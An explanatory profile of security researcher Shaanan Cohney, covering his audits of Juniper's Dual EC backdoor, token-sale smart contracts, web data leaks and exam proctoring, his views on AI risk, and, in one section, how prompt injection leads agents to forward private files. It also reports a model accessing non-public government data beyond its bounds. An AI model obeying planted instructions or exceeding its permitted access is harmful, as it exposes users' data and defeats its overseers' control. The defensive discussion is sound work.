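# Shaanan Cohney on AI security, regulation and technology law in Australia

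## Who is Shaanan Cohney, and what is his expertise?

Shaanan Cohney is a computer scientist who studies computer security and how computer systems interact with the law. He has been an assistant professor at Tufts University in Massachusetts since August 1, 2026. Before that, he had taught since 2021 at the University of Melbourne, where he wrote about how Australia should regulate technology companies. His research covers cryptography, digital tokens, website testing and the software that universities use to watch students during exams. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Shaanan Cohney* page also lists articles he has written for the general public on the risks of artificial intelligence, on Big Tech and on the plan to ban children from social media.

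### Career

Cohney completed a science degree and a diploma of music at the University of Melbourne in 2014, then moved to the University of Pennsylvania. There he earned a master's degree in computer science in 2016 and both a doctorate and a master's in law in 2020, according to The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics. During his doctorate, he worked in Washington twice. In 2018 he was a cybersecurity fellow in the office of US Senator Ron Wyden, and in 2019 he worked on antitrust at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law. Tufts University describes him as the first holder of the Geller Fellowship there. He then held a research post at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy before returning to Melbourne.

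Cohney's law degree is a master's, not the JD that most American lawyers hold, and neither university mentions any legal practice. He is a technologist with legal training who has worked in a legislature and at a regulator.

At Melbourne he rose to senior lecturer and deputy head of school. Tufts University's *Shaanan Cohney Joins the Department of Computer Science* compares the Australian rank to an American associate professorship, and the university's *Tufts Welcomes New Faculty in 2026* (2026) adds that the post was tenured. He also held an Australian Research Council fellowship for early-career researchers, which funds three years of independent work. Many pages about Cohney still list his Melbourne job as current.

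Cohney was also affiliated with the University of Melbourne's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics, which the university describes as a joint creation of its engineering faculty and law school. The centre lists his university profile, *Shaanan Cohney*, under its research theme leaders. The profile is undated and predates his move to Tufts, so it is unclear whether he still holds the role.

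### Three studies of what systems actually do

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Organisations use these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt private traffic sent across the public internet. The code could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt that traffic. Juniper released a fix but declined to explain further, so Cohney, then a doctoral student, and nine colleagues set out to reconstruct what had happened. They published their findings in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) and retold the story for a wider readership in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018).

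Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A device makes them with a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a small secret value into a long stream of random-looking digits. ScreenOS used one called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency designed. Dual EC has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve related by P = dQ for some number d. No publicly known method recovers d from P and Q, but whoever chooses Q can choose it so that they know d. A person who knows d needs only a short run of the generator's output to work out its internal state and predict what comes next. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007.

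In October 2013, after the US standards agency withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC, Juniper published a support article naming two safeguards in ScreenOS. The software used a Q that Juniper had generated itself, and it fed Dual EC's output into a second generator of a different design, so that raw output should never leave the device.

Checkoway and colleagues had no access to Juniper's source code, so they reverse-engineered dozens of released versions spanning nearly a decade. They found that the second safeguard had never worked. Because of a programming error in the 2008 release, the second generator did not run in the default configuration, and devices sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release also changed how ScreenOS set up connections, in ways that made the weakness much easier to exploit. The first safeguard was compromised around 2012, when someone broke into Juniper's code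 base and replaced Q. Official releases carried the intruder's constant from September 2012 until December 2015, so the 2013 assurance was wrong on this point as well, though Juniper may not have known it.

To confirm the analysis, the team bought a Juniper device, installed a Q they had generated themselves, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection using only its recorded traffic. Some real connections would have been harder to decrypt, such as those that also relied on a strong shared password. The team could not tell from the software who the intruder was, or whether anyone had ever known the d for Juniper's original Q.

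Two details of the case are relevant to Cohney's later interests. First, an accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS as using the second generator without noticing that it never ran. Second, the case bears on a long dispute about "exceptional access", the demand that companies build encryption that police can open with a court order. Critics usually worry that somebody will steal the key, but this intruder didn't need to steal one because they could alter the encryption itself, and no test of the output could have detected the change. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes an exceptional access system should have to show that it cannot be subverted in the same way.

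Software can also fail to do what was promised without anyone attacking it. In 2017 start-ups raised billions of dollars through initial coin offerings, sales of digital tokens that would let buyers use a network the sellers planned to build, or give them a say in it. Enthusiasts held that buyers needed little protection from regulators because "smart contracts", programs that carry out rules automatically, would bind the sellers. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) checked whether the programs did so. Cohney was the computer scientist on the team; the other three came from law. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who contributed most.

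They took the 50 offerings that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total, and compared the sellers' public documents with the code, which they could audit for 45 of the tokens. They looked for limits on the supply of tokens, for "burning" (destroying tokens to keep them scarce) and for vesting, which stops founders from selling their own tokens and walking away.

| Promise | Sellers who made it | Found in the code | Not found in the code |
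|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Burning | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Vesting | 36 | 11 | 25 |

The vesting row shows that buyers had to trust the founders, which the technology was supposed to make unnecessary. It does not show 25 broken promises, because a seller might honour vesting through an ordinary contract, and many of the documents never said that code would enforce it. The failure to disclose modification is harder to excuse. Twelve of the 50 offerings had code that let a central party alter the token after the sale, and only four of those sellers had disclosed it.

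Buyers apparently did not care much whether sellers wrote their promises into code. Tokens whose sellers promised vesting did better on the market than those whose sellers did not, but coding the promise made no clear difference to returns. Four of the five most popular English-language rating sites gave no information about code quality. Cohney and colleagues conclude that nobody reads smart contracts.

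They acknowledge that the sample is "neither comprehensive nor representative" of that year's offerings and that they audited the code as a sophisticated investor short of time might. They invite corrections of anything they missed. The legal scholar Saule Omarova admired the work, but noted in *Understanding ICOs* (2019) that it does not try to settle the larger question of what role law should have in an automated economy.

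With websites, there is often no promise to check. When a browser opens a page, it usually requests data from a server through an application programming interface (API), a set of agreed requests and replies. The reply may contain more data than the page displays. For example, an online shop's page might request only an item's stock status but also receive the shop's profit margin. The page doesn't show the margin, but anyone who inspects the traffic can read it. Security specialists call this excessive data exposure, and in 2019 the Open Web Application Security Project ranked it third among API vulnerabilities.

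Such leaks are hard to find automatically, because nothing crashes and a testing program has no standard for what the page should receive. In *EDEFuzz*, published in 2024, Pan, Cohney and colleagues described a tool that tests whether a page needs each field the server sends. The tool records one visit to the page, including the server's reply, then replays the visit on a local copy with a single field deleted from the reply. If the page's structure stays the same, the field was probably unnecessary, and the tool flags it before testing the next. Replaying a recording avoids sending the live site many requests, and it keeps everything else constant, so any change in the page must come from the deletion.

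Lianglu Pan, the lead author, wrote the work up in a doctoral thesis that Cohney co-supervised. In *Advancing Practical Automated Security Testing for Web Applications*, Pan (2025) reports that 98.65% of the fields the tool flagged in a controlled study of Australian websites were truly excessive. That figure does not show what share of all the leaks the tool caught, and a person still has to judge whether an excessive field is sensitive. The team also tried the tool on the 69 of the world's 200 most popular sites that were technically suited to it. Across the project, they found five leaks serious enough to report at once. All five organisations acknowledged the reports, and two had fixed the problem by the time the team submitted the paper.

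The tool is no longer the best of its kind. A later system, *Mockingbird*, found more of the leaks in eight open-source web projects than the best earlier tool, with fewer false alarms, and ran nearly 20 times as fast.

In the Juniper, token-sale and EDEFuzz studies, the researchers tested what a system does instead of relying on a description of it. Juniper and the token sellers had each made a claim in plain English, and the researchers examined the software to see whether it held. EDEFuzz measures a website against what its own page needs, not against a claim by its makers. The shared approach is an inference from a selection of Cohney's work. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Shaanan Cohney* research profile lists 32 scholarly works, and some of them build new systems instead of auditing old ones, such as a design for messages whose senders can later deny having written them. The exam-software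 studies are closer to the audits.

### Where AI comes in

Much of the public argument about AI concerns large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in response to requests. "Generative AI" is a broader term for AI that produces text, images, code or other content. Training adjusts a vast number of a language model's internal values until it predicts text well. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. This is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

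Tufts and Melbourne describe Cohney's research in terms of security, privacy, cryptography, law and policy. He does not specialise in AI training or alignment, and none of the papers that Melbourne highlights is about how to build a language model or shape its behaviour. His work as a supervisor is closer to AI. Since 2025 one of his doctoral students has been working on defences against prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions contained in text it reads, against its user's wishes. A master's student used language models to search for software vulnerabilities.

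How far his methods would carry over to AI is a matter of inference. An expert can read a token's smart contract line by line and say what it will do, but nobody can yet do that with the internal values of a large model. An audit like the Juniper or token-sale ones would therefore cover only the ordinary software around the model. It could check what data a chatbot service sends, who can see it, and whether a promised safeguard is switched on. EDEFuzz looks like a more promising precedent because it changes one thing in the input and watches the output, which doesn't require seeing inside the system. But it relied on keeping everything else constant, and a language model can answer the same request differently twice, so a tester would need many runs where EDEFuzz needed one.

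Cohney has direct experience of work similar to checking whether an AI product keeps its maker's promises about security or privacy. He is also well informed about how capable future models might become and whether their developers will be able to control them, but those questions are outside his specialty as a computer scientist, so his opinions on them should be judged by the arguments he gives.

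## What risks does Cohney see in ChatGPT and more powerful AI?

Cohney thinks that AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes both deserve attention, and he declines to say which matter more. He set out this view in two versions of an essay for general readers, written with Simon Coghlan, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne. They wrote the first, *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* (Coghlan and Cohney, 2023), about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The later version, the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, is undated but discusses events of 2026. Its byline still lists Cohney at Melbourne, so they probably finished it before he moved to Tufts that August.

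### Two camps, described twice

In 2023 Coghlan and Cohney divided experts worried about AI into an "AI Alignment" camp and an "AI Ethics" camp. People in the alignment camp fear that autocrats could turn AI into a weapon of mass destruction. They also fear that even careful programmers may build a system that relentlessly pursues goals contrary to human interests, and that such a system could threaten humanity if it were clever enough. Coghlan and Cohney placed Elon Musk in this camp, along with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. Hinton compared the new systems to 10,000 people who instantly know whatever any one of them learns.

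The ethics camp is concerned with harm that is already happening. Language models absorb prejudices from their training text, so a model writing a short story about a doctor will probably call the doctor "he". That harm is small, but similar biases show up in the algorithms that help decide who gets bail. The researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru have also warned about misinformation and deepfakes. Some in this camp distrust the other camp, saying that many of its members are wealthy white men with something to gain from talk of extinction. A few commentators want that talk to stop altogether.

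The later version calls the first camp "AI Safety" and gives much more space to governments. Coghlan and Cohney describe an arms race in which the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Chinese developers found ways to do more with the chips they had, and the US government then put American supremacy ahead of balancing regulation with innovation. They also write that China now outpaces the US in AI research, but don't say by what measure. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models were still American.

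Military use is new as well. Anthropic, an AI company that Coghlan and Cohney treat as typical of the safety camp, tried to bar the US Department of War from applying its AI to mass surveillance of people inside the United States. In response, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Altman then let the department use OpenAI's technology. The leaders of both companies talk about catastrophe, but the companies behaved quite differently with a military customer, so an executive's camp may not be a good guide to what their company will do.

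The ethics camp changes even more. Bias, its main complaint in 2023, is reduced to a passing mention of social justice, and Bender, Gebru and the environment are no longer mentioned. The focus is now on unreliable tools and people who trust them too much. Workers may lose skills they no longer practise, and then accept poor results because they can't tell the difference. In the Australian state of Victoria, a King's Counsel (a senior barrister), a junior barrister and their solicitor faced referral to professional bodies over false AI-generated material in their court papers. Consultants and academics have sent the government inaccurate submissions written with AI.

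Coghlan and Cohney don't explain why they dropped the older complaints, and the people who made those complaints still stand by them. In *How to Fight Big Tech’s Hype and Create the Future We Want*, Bender and Hanna list damage to jobs, health, society and the environment.

The later version of the essay describes a fear that "a self-aware AI could be destructive", which is less clear than the 2023 version's description of a system with the wrong goals. A chess program can beat its owner without being aware of anything, and a more powerful system could likewise do damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

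Neither version picks a side. The 2023 version reasons that society can deal with AI's immediate effects while it continues to think about later dangers. The later version relies more on uncertainty, since experts disagree and nobody knows how far the technology will go. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of the five experts answered no. Coghlan was on that panel but Cohney was not, so it doesn't show what Cohney thinks.

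### Are language models nearing their limits?

The later version leaves this question open. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, says that language models are reaching their limits, while Altman believes they are on the way to superhuman AI. Coghlan and Cohney add that earlier leaps in AI gave way to "winters" in which progress slowed for years.

A result from late 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that a limit is close. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it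 the next day, according to its report *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI also progressed outside mathematics. Coghlan and Cohney write in the later version that AI models can finish in minutes some tasks that would take a skilled professional a full day, and that the models have become more powerful than even experts expected.

Someone who agrees with Marcus could reply that a language model working with a proof checker is more than a language model. This may be true, but the reply makes the claim much narrower, because developers can give a model any tool that helps.

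This doesn't prove Altman right either. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because the checker rejects a bad step and the model can try again. There is no comparable check when a lawyer asks for precedents, and an invented case looks just like a real one until somebody looks it up. This is probably why AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis while lawyers still get into trouble for trusting it.

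### Does taking both sides seriously set any priorities?

Coghlan and Cohney say that both camps raise issues "worth pondering", whether or not AI's capabilities make another large jump. But a regulator's engineer can't audit bail software and test a new language model at the same time, and Coghlan and Cohney don't say in either version of their essay which job should come first. The size of the next jump should affect the answer, because the fear of superintelligence would be much less warranted if progress had stalled. Progress has continued, so the case for spending money to address that fear is stronger than it was in 2023.

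Their position suggests starting with measures that help whichever camp is right, although they don't say so themselves. Limits on AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, are a good candidate. In October 2026 Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site, reported OpenAI's admission that one of its models had accessed more non-public government data, after the prime minister had already rebuked the company. The ethics camp can object that the breach harms people today, and the safety camp that a company failed to keep its model within bounds, which will matter more as models become more capable.

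Other spending, such as auditing bail software or researching how to control superintelligence, addresses only one kind of risk, so a government has to make an awkward comparison between them. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. With about eight billion people alive, even the lower figure implies 800 million expected deaths. A sceptic who thinks Hinton's estimate is a thousand times too high would still expect 800,000. By this arithmetic, preventing catastrophe should take priority over almost any other use of the money.

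The best reply is to question the inputs to the calculation. Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. A large expected loss also justifies spending only if the spending reduces that loss. An auditor can measure bias in software before and after a repair, but there is no way to measure whether a year of safety research made extinction less likely.

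So the disagreement is largely about how far to act on numbers that no one can test, and "take both seriously" doesn't settle that. It also won't satisfy everyone in the ethics camp. Bender and Hanna regard many of the grand claims about AI as bogus, and people who reject those claims have no reason to fund even part of the work that follows from them.

### What happens to the words people type

Cohney has said little publicly about ChatGPT's security and privacy risks, which are the ones closest to his own field. The University of Melbourne lists four of his articles for general readers, and only the essay with Coghlan is about AI. He discusses neither risk in any known press interview. The 2023 version of the essay mentions privacy once, when it notes that Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over the issue, and the later version leaves this out.

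A chatbot such as ChatGPT poses a privacy risk because whatever a user types goes to its developer's computers, and the developer may keep or reuse it. That information can include details about people who don't use the chatbot themselves. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded a spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT, according to iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2025).

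Such a mistake is hard to undo. ESET's *Is ChatGPT safe?*, a 2026 guide from a company that sells security software, warns that OpenAI stores chats and does not immediately remove deleted ones. The solicitor Amelia Sakaris (2025) points out in *Privacy Awareness Week* that OpenAI may also train its models on what people type unless they opt out. Language models often memorise personal information from their training text, according to King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*. This also affects people who never use a chatbot. Uri Gal (2023) argued in *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* that anyone who had ever posted online should be concerned.

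By 2026 the volume of stored conversations had become a hazard in itself. Hoodline's *Chatbot Confessional* (2026) describes a chat app from an outside developer that left about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users open to anyone who knew where to look. Some contained highly sensitive questions and uploaded documents. The security company Malwarebytes blamed a wrongly configured database, and the developer closed it after a warning. The leak came from an ordinary software fault, not the language model. Cohney's research on websites that send out too much data deals with a related kind of fault.

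Employers may not know what their staff have shared. More than half of employees in Australia and New Zealand use personal AI accounts at work, according to the security vendor Netskope, whose figure Cyber Daily published in October 2026. Netskope sells products that address this problem, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

### Prompt injection

Better settings and more careful staff would prevent many privacy failures. Prompt injection is harder to deal with because it exploits the way language models work. A model receives the user's request and the material it has to work on as one run of text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from content. If someone asks an agent to summarise the day's email and one message contains an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger, the agent may forward them.

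Older software had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by keeping commands and data apart. Nobody has found a way to separate the two as cleanly in language models, which are useful because they can act on ordinary writing.

The damage an attack can do depends on what the model can do. When ChatGPT only produced text, a successful injection might give the user a misleading answer. An agent with access to the user's accounts can also send email and spend money. Shops are adopting agents too. Startup Daily's *AI/Machine Learning* page describes a plan by the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, reported in January 2026, to have its chatbot, Olive, plan meals and apply loyalty discounts. An attacker could leave instructions in any web page or message that an agent reads during such tasks.

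Developers have built defences against prompt injection, with mixed results. In a 2026 entry on his blog, collected in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the software developer Simon Willison discusses a protective mode that Anthropic had made the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Willison considers among the most credible on this subject, found an attack on that mode that he says works 80% of the time. That figure is for one attack on one product, so it isn't a general failure rate, but an attacker needs only one method that works.

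Companies can fix specific security flaws once someone reports them. Hoodline reports, for example, that in February 2026 OpenAI closed a hidden route by which data could leave the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A fix like this blocks one way of stealing data, but the model remains just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

Cohney supervises a doctoral student, Yuhao Sun, whose project is titled "How to mitigate prompt injection". "Mitigate" is a sensible word because no one can reliably stop a model from following instructions planted in the text it processes. A developer can still limit the damage, for instance by requiring the user's approval before an agent spends money, or by cutting off its access to private files while it reads unfamiliar web pages. Both precautions make the agent less convenient, and a user who has to approve every purchase may soon start doing so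 without looking.

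## What did Cohney's research on exam software find, and what does it imply about cheating with AI?

Cohney and his co-authors studied remote proctoring software, which monitors or restricts a student's computer during an exam taken off campus. They found that the products most American law schools used were easy to defeat and took sweeping control of students' laptops. The most popular one also relied on face recognition that often failed to recognise the right person. Cohney has made no known public statement about students who cheat with generative AI, so any lesson about AI is an inference from this research. The main lesson is that a university can't rely on software running on a student's own computer to keep AI out of an exam.

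### What the software does to a laptop

Law students have strong reasons to cheat, because a single final exam usually decides at least 85% of a law school grade and the bar exam decides who may practise. In *Watching the watchers* (2022), Cohney, Princeton computer scientists Ben Burgess and Edward Felten, and Avi Ginsberg of Georgetown Law surveyed the top 180 US law schools and every state bar to learn which exam software they used. Four products accounted for about 93% of the schools that answered and for all the remote bar exams.

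| Product | Law schools using it | Face check | Takes screenshots | Runs in the background after an exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examplify | 99 | Automated | No | Yes |
| Exam4 | 52 | None | No | No, if the exam ends normally |
| Electronic Blue Book | 13 | None | No | No |
| ILG Exam360 | 1 | Automated, plus a person on a webcam call | Yes | No, if the exam ends normally |

The team had no source code, so they took the released programs apart, watched them run and intercepted their network traffic. They wanted to know whether each product delivered the security it promised, what students gave up in return, and whether its checks treated everyone equally. They considered three kinds of cheater: an ordinary law student, a law student with a computer science background, and an expert in taking software apart. Few law students have the expert's skills, but someone spending hundreds of thousands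 of dollars on a degree might pay a few thousand for help. The team left the vendors' servers alone and told the vendors what they had found.

Cohney and his colleagues concluded that students could bypass every anti-cheating measure in the exam software they studied. Some of the attacks needed no programming, and a student with a computer science background could manage many of the others. The attacks are possible because the student owns and fully controls the computer. A vendor can make cheating slower and harder, but a determined student with enough time will succeed. Some Intel chips could shield a program from the computer's owner, which might have helped, but Intel was dropping the feature from its consumer chips after repeated security problems.

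The software needs deep access to the computer to do even this much. Examplify installed a service that ran constantly, even when the program was closed. It recorded which applications were running and sent the record to the vendor the next time the student opened Examplify, so the vendor could learn what a student had been doing before the exam. Any flaw in such a service would also give an attacker a way into the whole machine. Students who refused to install it could not take the exam, so their consent was close to meaningless.

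### Who fails the face check

Examplify compared the student's face with a stored photograph before the exam. Institutions could also have it repeat the check at intervals during the exam to make sure that nobody had swapped places. Its maker used face-api.js, a free face-recognition system, with the models that came with it.

A system like this can reject the right student (a false non-match) or accept an impostor (a false match). Burgess and colleagues tested face-api.js and four leading alternatives on large collections of photographs. Across four collections, face-api.js rejected the right person 11.47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0.66% to 22%. Switching to another system would not have solved the problem. VGG-Face rejected the right person no more than 4.1% of the time, but it accepted the wrong person between 42% and 83% of the time, so it would have let through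 many hired test-takers.

The team also broke down the false non-matches by race, using three collections that had suitable labels. These are the rates for face-api.js:

| Photo collection | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | no figure |
| LFWA+ | 23% | 22% | 18% | no figure | 21% |
| VGGFace2 | 20% | 13% | 14% | no figure | 11% |

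In the VGGFace2 photo collection, the system wrongly rejected Black people about one and a half times as often as white people. The gap nearly disappeared in LFWA+ and reversed in MORPH-II, where errors were rare for everyone. So the system can treat groups unequally, and the size and direction of the gap depend on the photographs. A vendor can't correct for a bias that changes with the lighting and the camera. Burgess and colleagues add that skin tone probably matters more than race, but the collections had labels only for race.

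Other accounts of the research make broader claims. In *Unis are using AI to keep students from cheating* (The Next Web, 2021), an article for general readers, Cohney, Coghlan and two other Melbourne academics said that the algorithms of "the major US-based manufacturers" identify darker-skinned faces less accurately. The published tests cover only one manufacturer's algorithm, and only one of the three collections of photographs shows a large gap between Black and white people. Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues write in *Re-Examining the Examiners* (2026) that the bias led to false accusations of cheating, but Burgess and colleagues tested photographs and did not look at any accusations.

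Better evidence of harm comes from a study by Yoder-Himes and colleagues, which Hutchinson and colleagues also describe. It followed 357 students in four courses and found that proctoring software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often.

A person is supposed to review the software's flags before deciding whether a student cheated, but Burgess and colleagues worry that starting from a flag creates a presumption of guilt. In their article for The Next Web, Cohney and his co-authors add that even questioning a student over a baseless flag can be unfair and traumatic.

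### How universities chose it

Universities bought a lot of software in a hurry in 2020. For *Virtual Classrooms and Real Harms* (2020), Cohney, Teixeira and colleagues surveyed 49 instructors and 14 administrators at US universities about the platforms they used for remote teaching. Eight administrators said their institution had no formal process for choosing a new platform, and about half the instructors had security or privacy concerns. The samples were small, and the instructors were volunteers recruited partly through an online group for remote teachers, so these figures are not national estimates.

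The team also examined the 18 privacy policies covering 23 popular platforms. Eight policies allowed the company to share personal information with advertisers. Popular products were not noticeably more secure than less popular ones. US student privacy law was little help because the main federal statute dates from 1974 and regulates universities, not the companies that supply them.

Cohney and colleagues read 50 agreements that universities had signed with suppliers and found that the terms often protected students' data much better than the free version of the same product did. For instance, the University of Illinois got Zoom to agree that the university could run the service on its own computers. A lecturer who signs up for a free account gets none of these protections and may not realise it.

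Cohney's later paper on proctoring, *It's been Lovely Watching you* (2025), examines how institutions decide whether to use the software. According to Hutchinson and colleagues' summary, universities often lack the technical expertise or oversight to buy it well. They end up with weak encryption, poor control over who can see the data, and too little information about how long the vendor keeps it.

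Universities also have trouble checking what vendors tell them. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of technology leaders in higher education, found that they could see almost nothing of vendors' security and relied on questionnaires that the vendors filled in themselves. *Examining the Examiners* (2021) surveyed students, 97% of whom said they had been required to take a proctored exam. Many trusted the software because their university had chosen it, so their trust ultimately rested on the vendor's description of its own product. An audit like the one by Burgess and colleagues would give universities independent evidence, but few have the staff to do one.

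Universities may decide whether to keep exam software for reasons other than security. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment* gives three reasons for no longer paying for a campus-wide product: falling use, rising licence costs and harm to students' experience of learning. The university's business school kept the software for the 2024–25 academic year.

### The case for remote proctoring

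Some students can only take an exam remotely. In *Every Exam They Take, We'll Be Watching Them*, the engineering educator Aditya Johri writes that he used to make online students come to campus for the final, but the set time didn't work for many of them. Someone with a full-time job, small children or a home several hours from campus may have enrolled online for that reason. A computing department made a related argument in UW Bothell's *Statement against banning online proctoring in fully online programs* (2023), which opposed a plan to end an exception for students who had deliberately chosen a fully online programme.

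Test-takers have also become more accepting of the software. Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 127 people who had taken remotely proctored exams, repeating a survey from 2020. In the new survey, 77% thought the trade-off between privacy and exam integrity was sensible, up from 41%, and 53% preferred online exams to traditional ones. The researchers attribute the change to convenience and growing resignation about privacy. It may also reflect a difference in who answered, since older people taking professional exams may never have minded the monitoring much. People aged 18 to 24 made up 72% of the first sample but only about 8% of the second, and most of the second group were not students.

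A defender of the software can also point out that people still use locks even though most can be bypassed. Burgess and colleagues showed how students could cheat but didn't measure how many do. The evidence on deterrence is mixed. One study cited by Hutchinson and colleagues found that average scores fell after a university introduced a program that locks down the student's browser, as you would expect if the program had stopped some cheating. Another found no significant difference between proctored and unproctored exams.

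A speaker in ADCET's *Rethinking Examinations in the Age of AI*, whose institution has used live online supervisors since 2017, complains that universities treat very different exam supervision services as the same. The complaint is fair, because a human supervisor who checks a student's identity card over a webcam avoids the errors of an automated face check. The exam still runs on a computer that the student controls, however.

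In an article for The Next Web, Cohney and his co-authors said universities should tell students how exam software works and what happens to their data, and offer a real alternative, such as sitting the exam in person. They accepted that universities can't always replace exams with something else, and Cohney has not called for a ban on the software.

### What AI changes

In their paper, Burgess and colleagues expected a cheating law student to prepare answers in advance or message a friend during the exam. A chatbot is better for cheating than either method because it can answer questions in seconds without having them in advance, and it won't report the student.

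*Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI's rise?* (Rowsell, 2026) describes a British report in which 94% of students said they used AI to help with assessed work. That figure doesn't measure cheating, because many universities allow some uses of AI, and asking a chatbot to explain a lecture is very different from handing in an essay it wrote. Estimates of cheating are much less reliable. One American professor told Rowsell that "just about every single one" of his students cheats with AI, but he was speaking only of his own classes. Dave Hitchcock, a historian at Canterbury Christ Church University, said that cheating had become harder to define.

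AI has undermined the main advice in *Watching the watchers*. Burgess and colleagues recommended that teachers set work in which cheating brings little advantage, such as projects and open-book essays with unrestricted access to resources. This was sensible in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, because students still had to do the thinking themselves. Today a language model can do most of a project for them. Such work can still be a good way to learn, but the finished product is much weaker evidence of what the student can do.

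Their fallback advice has held up better over time. They said that if a school must hold an exam, it should let students either use a school-provided computer or write on paper in front of a live supervisor. Both options avoid the main weakness they found, which is that the student controls the machine.

AI probably makes that weakness worse. The team ranked attacks by the skill they required, and many were beyond a law student who couldn't program. Language models have since become very good at programming, so students can now get much of that skill from a model, and vendors can rely less each year on students lacking it. Nobody has published a test of this on the four products, and their makers may have improved them since 2022.

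### One programming subject, three assessments

A university might teach first-year programming to 200 students, some of whom live far from campus. It might want at least part of the mark to come from secure assessment, where it can confirm who did the work and with what help. Cohney has not published an analysis of such a case, but his research helps to compare the options.

If the lecturer sets a take-home task, the university can verify that the code runs but not who wrote it, and current AI models can easily do a first-year exercise. The university collects little data, just the code and perhaps a history of drafts. Errors hurt honest students. Some lose ground to classmates who used AI, and others face an accusation they can't disprove, since their own code may look just like a model's. The lecturer could ask each student to explain the code and change it on the spot, which is much harder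 to fake. At 15 minutes each, that would take 50 hours of staff time.

A remotely proctored exam gives the university some evidence that the right person is at the keyboard, and weaker evidence that nobody and nothing is helping them. But it collects far more data than the other two: video of the student's face and room, and a record of what is running on their computer. An automated face check with the average error rate that Burgess and colleagues measured, tried once per student, would wrongly reject about 23 of the 200 students before the exam started. The error rate for real students at a desk might be higher or lower than it was for the photographs. A rejected student has to sort out the problem while the others begin, and a student with an unreliable internet connection may have to do the same. In the Next Web article, Cohney and his co-authors mention an incident in which 41% of students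 had technical problems.

A supervised exam on campus is the most secure, especially on the university's own computers. A supervisor can check identity cards, and the university controls what each machine can run and whether it can reach the internet. The university needs to keep little more than an attendance list and the answers. Students needn't go back to pen and paper. Panellists quoted in UTS's *AI and post-pandemic proctoring* (2022) stressed that an online exam is not the same as a remotely proctored one, and a programmer can write and run code in a supervised room as easily as at home.

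Michael Draper, a professor of legal education at Swansea University, has gone back to handwritten exams in person, but he told Rowsell that even these may not be enough. In 2025 Meta sold more than seven million pairs of AI glasses, which have a camera, a microphone and tiny speakers, and a supervisor can't easily tell them from ordinary glasses. A two-hour exam can also test only some of a programmer's skills. It can show whether a student understands loops, but not whether they can build and maintain a large program, which they will probably use AI to do at work.

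A reasonable design would therefore use the take-home task mainly for practice and feedback, and require students to pass the supervised exam to pass the subject. This is hardest on distant students, who have to travel or take a day off work. The university could rent a supervised room near them, perhaps at another university or a public library, and send laptops. That would cost the university more than a software licence, but those students wouldn't have to accept surveillance at home. For students who can't reach such a room, the next best option would be a live supervisor on a webcam and a laptop borrowed from the university.

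## How does Cohney think Australia should regulate technology companies, and what would that mean for AI?

Cohney wants Australia to rely less on users agreeing to terms they haven't read and more on fixed duties for companies, with regulators that have the technical staff to check compliance. He has argued this about digital platforms such as Facebook and Google, not AI. He has made no known public statement on what AI law Australia should pass, though a 2023 submission he contributed to comes close on the reuse of data. Some of his platform proposals would work well for regulating AI companies, but notice and takedown would not cover most of what a chatbot does.

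Cohney developed the proposals with Suelette Dreyfus and Liam Harding, colleagues at the University of Melbourne. *Strengthening Australian Consumer Protection in the era of Digital Platforms* (Cohney, Harding and Dreyfus, 2023), written mainly by Cohney and Harding, was a submission to a Treasury consultation on reforms that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had recommended. The team then wrote an article for general readers, *We need to keep Big Tech in check* (Pursuit, 2024), which set out four priorities and appeared in the university's magazine on 10 January 2024. It differs from the submission in some important ways.

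### Notice and takedown

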